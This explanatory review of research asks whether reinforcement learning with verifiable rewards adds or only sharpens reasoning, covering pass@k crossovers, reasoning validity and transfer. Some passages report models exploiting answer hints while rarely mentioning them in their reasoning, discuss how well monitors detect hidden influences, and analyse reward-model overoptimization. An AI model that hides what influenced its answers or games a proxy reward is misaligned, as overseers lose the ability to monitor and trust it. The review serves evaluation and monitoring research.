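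A language model gives every possible text some probability, so it is trivially true that a response already exists in the starting model's distribution. The claim is informative only if the response was probable enough for someone to find. If training raises the success rate on a problem from one in a million attempts to one in two, the problem counts as newly solved at $k=256$, but not at $k=10{,}000{,}000$, where the starting model would probably have solved it too. The perplexity results don't establish how easy a solution was to find, partly because they cover only two problems. Perplexity is also an average over tokens, so a single decisive token with a probability of one in a million would raise the perplexity of a 1,000-token response by only about 1.4%.

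Even pure sharpening can be very valuable. Raising a success rate from 1% to 80% adds only 8 points to pass@256, but it turns a model that nearly always fails into one that usually succeeds. The gains compound when a task has many steps. If a model gets each of ten independent steps right half the time, it completes the task about once in 1,000 attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds 60% of the time. Sharpening the steps would raise pass@256 on the whole task from about 22% to nearly 100%, which looks like a new ability.

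Zhou (2026) points out in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that large $k$ also has practical uses. If a program can check answers, a developer can sample hundreds and keep one that passes, so a trained model that solves fewer distinct problems would be the worse choice. Without such a check, nobody knows which of the 256 answers is right, and pass@1 is closer to what users experience.

### When a crossing is statistically real

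Both sides of the debate have usually taken it for granted that the two curves cross. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tests whether they do. The quantity of interest is the difference on the same problems:

$$D(k) = \text{pass@}k_{\text{trained}} - \text{pass@}k_{\text{start}}$$

A crossing requires $D$ to be positive at some $k$ and negative at a larger one. Separate error bars at each $k$ can't establish this, because each bar has its own chance of being wrong, and a claim about the whole curve has to account for all of them together. The usual remedy, a Bonferroni correction, widens every bar as though each $k$ added a separate risk of error. This is far too strict, because estimates at neighbouring values of $k$ reuse the same answers and are therefore correlated. In one simulated comparison, the correction detected a real loss 11% of the time, half as often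 as Yang's method.

Yang computes the difference for each problem at every $k$, then gives each problem a random weight and measures how much the average curve moves. Each problem keeps the same weight at every $k$, which preserves the correlation between neighbouring estimates. Repeating the random weighting thousands of times gives a band that contains the entire true curve with about 95% confidence. Yang certifies a crossing if the whole band lies above zero at some $k$ and below zero at a larger $k$.

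By this standard, most of the crossings that Yang examined were not established. Nine public models answered 1,000 problems under token limits between 3k and 16k. Yue and colleagues had used four of these models as evidence. All four visibly fell behind their starting models, at values of $k$ between 25 and 74, but only the 7B model's loss exceeded the band, by less than 0.1 points. No other crossing qualified, and this one no longer did after a correction for the number of models tested.

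An uncertified crossing may still be real. All four models falling behind by chance would be a modest coincidence, and Yang's test often had little power. In one comparison, it had only a 21% chance of detecting a loss of the estimated size. Adding problems helps much more than adding answers per problem, which leaves the data noise unchanged. In another comparison, at a strict significance threshold, 4,000 problems with 128 answers each gave an 88% chance of detecting a loss, while the same total number of answers spread over 1,000 problems gave a 49% chance.

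### How the token limit changes the result

Evaluators stop a response when it reaches a maximum length and count it as wrong if it hasn't given an answer by then. The limit often hurts the starting model more than the trained model. Yang tested DeepScaleR-1.5B and its starting model, R1-Distill-1.5B, on the same 1,000 problems with three length limits. The leads in the table are the trained model's advantage in percentage points.

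| Token limit | Starting model's outputs cut off | DeepScaleR's outputs cut off | Lead at $k=1$ | Lead at the largest $k$ | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8k | 30.6% | 12.2% | +19.1 | +0.5 ($k=64$) | None |
| 16k | 15.5% | 1.9% | +8.3 | −1.1 ($k=256$) | Visible, not certified |
| 32k | 5.6% | 0.4% | +7.6 | −1.5 ($k=64$) | Certified |

A tight output limit hid the crossing here and inflated the gain at $k=1$, where 11.5 of the 19.1 points disappeared when both models had room to finish. A tight limit can also make trained models look worse than they are. On programming problems, a 2k limit cut off half of the starting model's outputs, but 61% and 82% of the outputs from two trained models. At that limit, both trained models scored significantly below the starting model at every $k$ up to 64. With an 8k limit, both improved on the starting model's single-attempt score and showed no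 certified loss.

### Problems gained and problems lost

For a cleaner comparison, Yang assembled 1,060 competition problems, removed overlaps with DeepScaleR's training set, and sampled 128 answers to each with a 32k limit. At $k=n$, the pass@k estimate for a problem is 1 if any answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The difference between the models is then simply

$$D(n) = \frac{\text{problems gained} - \text{problems lost}}{\text{all problems}}$$

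A lost problem is one that the starting model solved at least once and the trained model never did. A gained problem is the reverse. The table's counts of gained problems are calculated from Yang's counts of lost problems and the overall differences.

| Trained model | Lead at $k=1$ | Lead at $k=128$ | Lost | Gained | Certified crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | 33 | 12 | Yes, first loss at $k$ of 11 to 61 |
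| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | 33 | 11 | Yes, first loss at $k$ of 12 to 63 |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | 14 | 22 | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | 22 | 21 | No |

Every trained model solved some problems its starting model had missed and missed some its starting model had solved. Whether the curves cross depends on which group is larger. The 7B models also had different training recipes from the 1.5B ones, so these results don't show that size prevents a crossing.

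Two AIME 2024 problems show how unevenly training can affect a model's performance. The starting model solved each in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one problem 105 times and the other not at all. The results were nearly the same in each half of the attempts, so chance in sampling doesn't explain the difference.

In the models whose curves cross, the lost problems make up about 2% to 3% of the total, and Yang describes them as locked onto a wrong answer. Over 99% of the responses to them finished normally with a boxed answer, so cut-offs and missing answers don't explain the losses. In the two 1.5B models, a single wrong answer made up 51% to 58% of the responses to these problems, compared with 32% on similarly hard problems that the models still solved. On one lost problem, the trained model's working included the overlap on which the correct solution depends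 but then dropped it, and 125 of 128 responses gave the same wrong fraction.

Removing the lost problems eliminates the crossing, which Yang presents as evidence that this small group causes it. At $k=n$ the crossing has to disappear, because without lost problems the difference can't be negative. Two further experiments are more informative. In an earlier comparison with a 16k limit, ProRL's model had lost 22 problems, and on 13 of them it still had no success after 4,352 attempts. Yang also had this model continue from the opening of a correct solution by the starting model. Given the first 128 tokens, it never reached the right answer, and given 4,096 tokens, it did so only 17% of the time.

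### Why training can lose a problem

In theory, rewarding correct answers should never make a problem harder. Under the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a success rate of $p$ becomes

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

which is larger than $p$ whenever $p$ is between 0 and 1. If training reached this solution, the trained model would lead at every $k$.

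Zhou attributes the losses to how few answers are sampled per problem in real training. The problems at risk, which Zhou calls boundary problems, are those that the starting model solves on less than 10% of attempts but has more than a 40% chance of solving at least once in 256 attempts. This means a success rate between about 0.2% and 10%. At a success rate of 1%, a group of eight answers contains no correct one 92% of the time. Such a group gives GRPO no learning signal, but updates from other problems keep changing the same parameters, so the model can stop producing the rare correct answer before training has ever rewarded it.

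To test this, Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B with ordinary GRPO and with a variant that protects difficult problems. For each problem, the variant samples eight answers from the starting model. If none is correct, it replaces the usual update with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Over three training seeds, ordinary GRPO lost boundary problems, while the variant preserved more of the rare correct answers and scored higher at both small and large $k$. Yang's two AIME problems had the same starting success rate but opposite outcomes, so that rate is not the whole explanation.

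Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, focus on updates on problems that the model can already solve. If one of eight answers is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which gives a pass@256 of almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256 further, but it can narrow the range of answers. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping after the fifth pass would have kept nearly all of the pass@1 gain.

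Learning from worked solutions seems less prone to these losses. Yang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in four short GRPO runs and one run of supervised fine-tuning on reference solutions, then sampled up to 4,096 answers per problem on 3,000 new problems. The four GRPO models fell behind the starting model at $k$ between 178 and 234. At $k=4{,}096$, they solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than the starting model, while the fine-tuned model solved 24 more. The fine-tuned model's lead is statistically secure, but only one of the four GRPO models has a certified crossing below the starting model, and the confidence bands for all four differences include zero at $k=4{,}096$. The reference solutions gave the fine-tuned model information that the GRPO runs never received, which is consistent with Yue and colleagues' result for distillation.

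### Evidence that training adds abilities

A falling pass@256 doesn't rule out new abilities, because losses can outnumber gains. In their overtraining study, Chen and colleagues tracked the problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable, mostly early in training, but more problems went from solvable to unsolved. They then restricted updates to problems on which all eight sampled answers were wrong. The reward for a wrong answer was −1, so these updates only made the sampled wrong answers less likely. These updates alone raised pass@256 above the starting model's on difficult tests.

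They turned this idea into a training method that gives the most weight to problems with no observed success. The trained model's pass@256 was within half a point of the starting model's on three benchmarks and 10 points higher on AIME 2025, a difference of three problems. These results show more clearly that the method avoids the losses of ordinary GRPO than that it extends what the model can solve. Ordinary GRPO scored 3.2 points below the starting model on MATH-500 and 6.6 points below it on AIME 2025.

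The best-known claim of expansion comes from NVIDIA's Prolonged Reinforcement Learning project, ProRL. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that ProRL showed many more training steps could expand a model's reasoning boundaries, but that after thousands of steps the gains shrank and performance stagnated or began to fall. On Yang's competition problems, ProRL's 1.5B model gained 11 problems and lost 33. This is evidence against a general expansion in mathematics, but ProRL's training also covered other domains, where a mathematics test can't detect an expansion.

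*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment, which applied reinforcement learning on mathematics to a pretrained model with a trillion parameters. Pass@1024 rose early in training, then levelled off while pass@1 kept climbing. Tang and colleagues interpret this as a phase of discovery followed by a phase of sharpening, so both sides of the debate would be right about different parts of the run.

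The early rise shows that training can improve the large-$k$ score, and the later plateau is milder than the decline Yue and colleagues found. But the pretrained starting model rarely wrote out its reasoning, and the reward also covered answer format, so some of the rise could come from learning to work through a problem and finish with a readable answer. Tang and colleagues call pretrained knowledge a "rigid upper bound" on what reinforcement learning can achieve, so they use "discovery" to mean unlocking abilities dormant in the model.

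Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, examined the internal activity of 13 versions of OLMo-2-1B saved during rule-based training. They planted arithmetic errors in correct solutions to GSM8K problems and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect the errors from that activity. The probes' AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 across all the versions. At the final answer token, however, a probe could distinguish early versions from late ones with an AUROC of 0.93. Bangera and Gupta conclude that training changed the model's output but not its internal representation of reasoning errors.

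This is weak evidence for sharpening in general. Representing an arithmetic slip is a small part of solving a problem, and training improved this model's pass@1 by only 3.3 points. The earliest version came from step 200, so the study can't show what changed before then, and Tang and colleagues' results suggest that early training matters most. Pass@256 also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%, or three more of the test's 128 problems. Bangera and Gupta take this rise as proof that the knowledge was already there, but a rise during training doesn't show what the model could do before training.

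### Measurements that would decide the question

To determine whether training gave a particular model a new ability, the evaluator must first fix a number of attempts. "New" can then mean that the starting model is very unlikely to solve the problem within, for example, 256 attempts. Showing this takes many more than 256 samples. If a model fails 256 times, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate extends to about 1.2%, and at that rate it would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in another 256 attempts. Ruling out even a 5% chance takes about 15,000 failures in a row. Evaluators also can't reliably extrapolate from 256 attempts to larger numbers, because success rates of 0.1% and 0.001% both usually produce zero successes in 256 attempts but give a pass@4096 of 98% and 4%, respectively.

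Evaluators can save compute by sampling in two stages. They first draw a few hundred answers per problem from each model to find the problems that seem gained or lost, then draw fresh samples from both models on only those problems. Without the fresh samples, they would count some chance differences as new abilities. A problem with a true success rate of 0.1% has a 77% chance of yielding no correct answer in 256 attempts and a 23% chance of yielding at least one in the next 256, even with no training in between.

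The evaluator should also give the starting model its best prompt and enough tokens to finish, and report how often each model's outputs are cut off. The evaluator should read the working behind rare successes, unless the problems can't be solved by guessing, such as programming tasks with thorough tests. Yang's paired band shows whether the two curves, taken as a whole, really cross.

The case for a new ability would be strong if the starting model failed thousands of times on a group of problems that the trained model regularly solved with valid working, and if this happened again when the developer repeated the training. If the starting model solved most of the same problems at a larger $k$ or with a better prompt, sharpening would be the better description. Problems that the model can no longer solve after training need a separate count, since the same run can add some abilities and destroy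 others. Most of the evidence so far comes from mathematics and from models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, so developers of much larger models would need to make these measurements on their own models before and after training.

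## Whether the reasoning is valid and carries over to new problems

When a trained model solves more problems, its developers often describe the improvement as better or more "genuine" reasoning. That phrase can refer to at least four properties, which an evaluator can test separately:

- **Validity:** the steps in the written working are correct and support the answer.
- **Dependence:** the model's answer depends on those steps.
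- **Robustness:** accuracy survives changes to a question that leave its difficulty alone.
- **Transfer:** the gain also appears in subjects that the training did not cover.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes an invalid solution that could pass a robustness test. The AIME 2024 problem concerns rhombuses centred on the origin with corners on the hyperbola $x^2/20 - y^2/24 = 1$. The task is to find the largest number that is below the squared diagonal $BD^2$ for every such rhombus. Qwen2.5-32B's solution treats the rhombus as a square, which should lead to 960. It then puts a corner too far from the centre, and this second error halves the result to the correct answer, 480.

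The two errors cancel for any hyperbola $x^2/p - y^2/q = 1$ with $q > p$, where the correct method and the faulty one both give $4pq/(q-p)$. An evaluator could therefore keep changing the numbers, and the faulty method would always give the right answer.

A model can also have some of the other properties without the rest. A model that remembers an answer can write a sound derivation that played no part in producing the answer, and an answer can depend entirely on a wrong step. A model might handle every rewording of an algebra problem and be no better at programming. A model that has only learned to finish its responses may score higher in many subjects without getting any individual step right more often.

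### Grading the steps

Wen and colleagues proposed CoT-pass@k, which uses the same estimator as pass@k but counts a correct answer only if its chain of thought (the working a model writes before its answer) is also correct. If 4 of 64 answers are correct but only one of the 4 has correct working, pass@16 is 0.69 and CoT-pass@16 is 0.25.

Wen and colleagues had too many long solutions to check by hand, so they used a language model with 8 billion parameters to judge each one three times. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with its trained version, DAPO-Qwen-32B, using up to 1,024 answers per problem. On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, the starting model caught up in pass@k, but the trained model kept a clear lead in CoT-pass@k at every $k$. The effect was less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, and the trained model did no better on Minerva.

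They also explain why a reward for answers alone might improve the steps. Suppose a share $p$ of responses have valid steps, and that valid and invalid responses reach the right answer with probabilities $\alpha$ and $\beta$. With large groups, their average GRPO advantages are

$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{-p\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward. With $p=0.3$, $\alpha=0.9$ and $\beta=0.2$, these are about +1.00 and −0.43, so training favours valid steps on average. But each invalid response that happens to reach the right answer still gets +1.20, exactly as much as a valid one that does. In this example, about a third of the rewarded responses have invalid steps. In Wen and colleagues' own training run, the model answered most of the easier training questions almost perfectly after 180 steps, while a substantial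 fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning.

The AIME result depends on the judge's accuracy. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested the judge by damaging 720 correct solutions. One edit changed a number in the middle of the working, and another deleted the last quarter. Both kept the correct final answer. Wen and colleagues' judge approved 90% of the undamaged solutions and 92% of those with a changed number. Of two larger judges, one approved 93% in both cases and the other 98%. Deleting the last quarter of the working barely changed the approval rates either. The larger judges rejected many solutions with a wrong final answer, but they were more lenient when the working agreed with that answer.

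A judge might reasonably overlook one altered number if the later steps still use the original, but failing to notice that a quarter of the argument is missing is harder to excuse. However, Taşaltı and colleagues planted these errors in long responses from newer models, so their audit doesn't directly measure how well the judge handled Wen and colleagues' solutions. The average gap between pass@k and CoT-pass@k was 19.7 points for Qwen2.5 models, so a judge did reject the reasoning behind many of their correct answers. For newer models, the gap was only 4.1 points. The AIME result remains some evidence that training improved the steps, but a small gap for a current model is very weak evidence that its steps are sound.

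Model judges are especially poor at noticing omissions. *LogicGraph* (2026) describes a solution that drew a conclusion from two facts without stating the rule connecting them. A formal logic checker rejected the step, but the model judges accepted it, perhaps because they filled in the rule themselves. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), model judges caught every planted contradiction on all five attempts, but caught only 42.0% of omissions at least once in five attempts. Judges also do worse on harder material. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark that took people more than 500 hours to annotate, reports that one step-checking model's score for finding errors fell from 78.3 on an older test to 37.3 on very difficult mathematics.

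Estimates of how often correct answers come from flawed reasoning depend on judges like these, so nobody has a firm figure. *FAPO* (2025) finds flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of correct responses from various models, and reports that the share falls during reinforcement learning but doesn't reach zero. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) finds a share of 50% to 69% for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using a different scoring threshold and different tasks.

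Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, compared a small model's reasoning steps on GSM8K before and after training. On problems that only the trained model solved, about 85% of its solutions had no detected error, compared with 0% for the starting model. The starting model could only score 0% on these problems, because the measure fails any response with a wrong answer. Their judge also classified only 57.8% of a human-labelled sample correctly. Before claiming that training improved the steps, an evaluator should have people grade a sample from both models and check the judge against those grades.

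### Whether the answer depends on the steps

Reading a model's reasoning can't establish whether its answer depends on that reasoning, since the model may settle on an answer and then write a plausible derivation. Researchers have to test this by changing something and observing the effect. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a supposed answer key in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning acknowledged it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gives the acknowledgement rates they found as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reinforcement learning improved these rates modestly before they levelled off. When models learned to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

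Young ran a similar test on 12 open models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint that all pointed to a wrong option. The models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 cases. According to a judge model, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, and the rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Models acknowledged information from a stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but a claim about their own previous answer only 35.5% of the time.

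These percentages depend heavily on how the test is set up. A second classifier put Young's overall rate at 82.6%, and the two classifiers' rates for Qwen3.5-27B differed by more than 30 points. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in the 2025 paper, which Young attributes to more explicit hints, a broader criterion and possible changes to the model. The test also compares finished models from different developers, so it can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Even when a model mentions a hint, its answer may not depend on the rest of its written reasoning.

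Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, compared the same models before and after RLVR. They cut off the working after each token $k$, made the model answer immediately, and recorded the probability $p_k$ of the answer it had originally given. With $T$ tokens of working in total, their measure of causal importance is

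$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the probability is 0.25 during the first half of the working and 0.9 from then on, CIR is about 0.12 (using natural logarithms). If it is 0.9 throughout, CIR is zero, and the working made no difference to the answer.

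Yu and colleagues also measured sufficiency, which is how often another model infers the same answer from the working alone as from the working and the question together. They removed the stated answer first. For Qwen2.5-3B, causal importance fell on 19 of 40 puzzle and reasoning tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points.

They then trained the model to answer directly, without working. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the direct version was about 5 points more accurate on average. On tasks where at least one measure was high, the version with working was 18 points more accurate. This supports the idea that low scores identify working the model doesn't need. Individual scores still need careful interpretation, because a model that solves a problem early and spends the rest of its working checking the result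 will also have a low CIR, and concise working that refers back to the question may have low sufficiency even if it is valid.

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, used hints to track two reasoning models over 800 training steps. A monitor model read each response and classified it as influenced by the hint or not. The monitorability score is the share of influenced responses that the monitor correctly identifies, multiplied by the share of uninfluenced responses that it correctly identifies. A monitor that identifies 80% of the first group and 75% of the second scores 0.60.

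Training on instruction-following data raised the monitorability score by 0.17 within 300 steps, compared with 0.11 for mathematics and 0.06 for science. Later gains were small for most kinds of data, and the score fell by 0.04 for mathematics. The early figures use each run's best point, so they include some lucky fluctuations. In a separate experiment with the smaller model, the score was 0.21 after training on hard problems and 0.39 after training on easy ones. Xiong and colleagues also found that monitorability tended to rise when the model attended less to its written reasoning and more to the prompt while producing the answer. A higher score therefore may not mean that the answer depends more on the written reasoning.

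The effect of reinforcement learning on answers thus varies with the task and the training data, but developers can improve faithfulness deliberately. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero and fine-tuned the model on 2, 8, 64 or 512 worked solutions before RLVR. With 64 or 512 solutions, its final CIR reached about 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without any. Rewarding causal importance or sufficiency directly also worked, without reducing accuracy. Since a model could raise its sufficiency by copying the question into its working, they repeated the measurement with paraphrases of the question removed, and the gains remained. In chess, *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) reports that altering a model's working changed its predictions much more when the model had been trained with supervision of its steps than when it had been trained with fine-tuning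 and ordinary GRPO.

### Changing the question

GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 benchmark, popularised robustness tests by turning grade-school problems into templates with interchangeable names and numbers. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) explains that changing a character's name leaves the task the same, so a drop in performance reveals a weakness that the original score did not show.

It is hard to alter a problem without changing its difficulty. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) requires meaning-preserving changes to keep the original numbers and answer and to pass a validity check. Even so, a question padded with irrelevant text takes more work to read. If careful human solvers also do worse on the new version, a model's lower score may not reflect a weakness specific to its reasoning.

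*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 automatic text changes to AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Leading commercial models were largely unaffected, except that Claude refused many of the altered prompts, which is more a failure to answer than a failure to reason. Open reasoning models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average, and up to 100% on some changes. They also did worse on later problems when solving several in one conversation. *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026) describes a Bangla test with irrelevant details added, on which standard models lost up to 41 points and reasoning models lost 14 to 20.

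These studies compare different models, so they don't show what reinforcement learning contributed. To measure that, an evaluator needs the starting model's scores on both the original and the changed questions, and should check how much of the gain carries over. Suppose training raises a score from 50% to 80% on the original questions and from 45% to 70% on the changed ones. The gain is 30 points on the original questions and 25 on the changed ones, so most of it carries over. Comparing only the drops between the two versions would make training look harmful, because the trained model drops 10 points and the starting model drops 5.

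A model can also seem fragile by chance. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) takes problems that a model always solves in their original form and rewrites each in up to seven ways. It labels the model's success "spurious" if accuracy on any one kind of rewrite falls by at least 25 points. Suppose a model's true success rate is 90% on every version of a problem, and an evaluator samples eight answers to each version. Even if all eight answers to the original are correct, there is about a 76% chance that at least one of seven rewrites shows a drop that large. Sampling a new set of answers to the original problem would show how much of the apparent drop is due to chance.

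An evaluator can also keep the question the same and vary the help given with it. *Beyond Accuracy* (NeurIPS 2025) uses a framework called SPARKLE to examine how models follow a plan, use supplied knowledge and work through a chain of subproblems. Giving models a human-written, step-by-step plan sometimes lowered their scores on the hardest benchmarks, but much less for models trained with reinforcement learning than for base or fine-tuned models. The paper suggests that this training helps models form and follow their own strategies. A simpler possibility is that the trained models pay less attention to the plan. They did not ignore everything added to the prompt, though, since supplied knowledge consistently helped them. The subproblems help test whether the reasoning is valid, because a model that solves the whole problem but fails a subproblem the solution relies on may have found the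 answer some other way.

### Gains in other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models that did well at mathematics and found that most failed to carry their gains into other areas. Models trained with reinforcement learning generally transferred better than those fine-tuned on worked solutions. Because the models also differed in size and data, they trained Qwen3-14B-Base both ways on the same mathematics problems. They fine-tuned one copy on a stronger model's solutions and trained the other using GRPO with rewards for correct answers. The table gives accuracy as a percentage.

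| Test | Starting model | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
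| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (recognising hallucinations) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The model trained with reinforcement learning improved on all eight tests outside mathematics, while the supervised one got worse on six. Some of these changes probably come from how the models formatted their answers. HaluEval usually asks yes-or-no questions, so guessing would score about 50%, and the supervised model's 2.3% suggests that it rarely gave an answer the software could read. The starting model's 10.7% on ACPBench is also suspiciously low, and both kinds of training raised it by more than 50 points. The 10.9-point gain in programming is better evidence that reasoning carries over, because the starting model already scored reasonably well there and the supervised model got worse.

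Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with an index, but the separate test scores are more informative. They divide each test's gain by its starting score, average these relative gains within a group of tests, and express the result as a percentage of the average relative gain in mathematics. Tests with low starting scores dominate the index. ACPBench alone accounts for about 87% of the trained model's relative gain on the four other reasoning tests. A small gain in mathematics can also inflate the index. A second supervised model, trained on solutions without long reasoning, had almost the same average as the first on those four tests but improved much less at mathematics, so its index was 741.5 compared with 68.6 for the first.

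The first version of the paper attributes the better transfer to reinforcement learning. The ICLR 2026 version, also titled *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, instead attributes it to on-policy training, in which a model learns from responses it generated itself, whether through rewards or supervised learning. This explanation fits the smaller changes that Huan and colleagues measured in the model's token probabilities. It fits less well with their measure of changes in internal activity. On the tests that need little reasoning, the average shift was almost the same for the two methods (36.9 and 38.2), although the test scores differed greatly.

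Transfer probably also depends on what the starting model already knows. Tu and colleagues report that earlier work found that mathematics, programming and science benefit from training in other areas, while logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables improve meaningfully when the training includes them. An average over "other subjects" could hide this difference.

### When a correct answer is enough

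People don't need to check a model's steps if it gets new problems right, they use only its answers, and the test problems resemble their own. Someone who needs a delivery route can compare its length with the alternatives and ignore how the model found it. Accuracy on new problems also gives a direct estimate of how often the model will be wrong, which no judge of reasoning can do as reliably.

The objection fails when people use the steps themselves. A student who learned from the rhombus solution would come to believe that every rhombus is a square. A proof consists of its steps, and *Hard2Verify* notes that full credit at the International Mathematical Olympiad requires every step to be correct and sufficiently supported. The steps matter in legal reasoning too. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had people and models evaluate one model's reasoning on 30 human rights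 cases, and cautions against judging the quality of its legal reasoning by the accuracy of its predictions.

When a model is used as a tutor, its explanation can be useful even if it reached the answer another way, as long as the steps are valid. But someone monitoring a model for misconduct wants to see what actually influenced it, including its mistakes, so invalid steps that reveal a bad motive are more useful than a flawless derivation written afterwards. The monitor doesn't need a complete record of the model's computation, and Young cites work arguing that imperfect reasoning can still be highly informative. But the monitor does need to know how often the reasoning omits important influences, and accuracy on new problems doesn't show this.

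## Overfitting to a learned reward

Developers often grade summaries, short stories and medical advice with a model much like the reward model used in training. The score can then keep rising long after the responses have stopped improving.

A reward model is least reliable on responses unlike those in its training comparisons. Suppose the compared answers were all 50 to 250 words long, and people usually chose the longer one. A reward model that adds one point per 100 words would fit those choices well. It would also score an 800-word answer 5.5 points higher than a 250-word one, and none of the comparisons could correct this. Reinforcement learning would push the language model towards such long answers.

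Random error in the scores does less harm. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a proxy reward that equals the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$. If both have normal distributions, each extra point of proxy reward brings on average

$$\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

points of true reward. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true reward, that is 0.8 points. The gain is smaller than it looks, but it never becomes a loss. A fall in true reward needs another explanation, and Gao and colleagues think the main one is that the link between the two rewards weakens as responses move away from the data.

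### How true reward rises and falls

Collecting enough human judgements to measure overfitting would be too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and tracked its gold score, which was not used in that training.

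The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gain in true reward followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})}$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. The slope of the curve is $a - b - b\log d$, so the peak is at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, where the gain is $bd$. The table uses $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$.

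| $d$ | KL divergence | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.8 (peak) |
| 8 | 64 | 1.3 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0.0 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.2 |

The gain always falls to zero at $e \approx 2.7$ times the distance $d$ at which it peaks. Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly as the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. A run whose gain peaked at step 400 would have lost all of it by about step 1,090.

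Larger reward models had about the same $a$ but a smaller $b$. Lowering $b$ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from $d = 4.5$ to $d = 10.3$ and raises the gain at the peak from 1.8 to 3.1. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference.

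Surprisingly, the KL penalty didn't raise the true reward at a given distance. It made the model stop sooner, much like ending the run early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. Collecting new comparisons during training looks more promising. If a developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages and trains a new reward model for each, the law predicts an extra gain of $b\,d\log k$, provided that $a$ and $b$ stay the same and the stages' distances sum to $d$.

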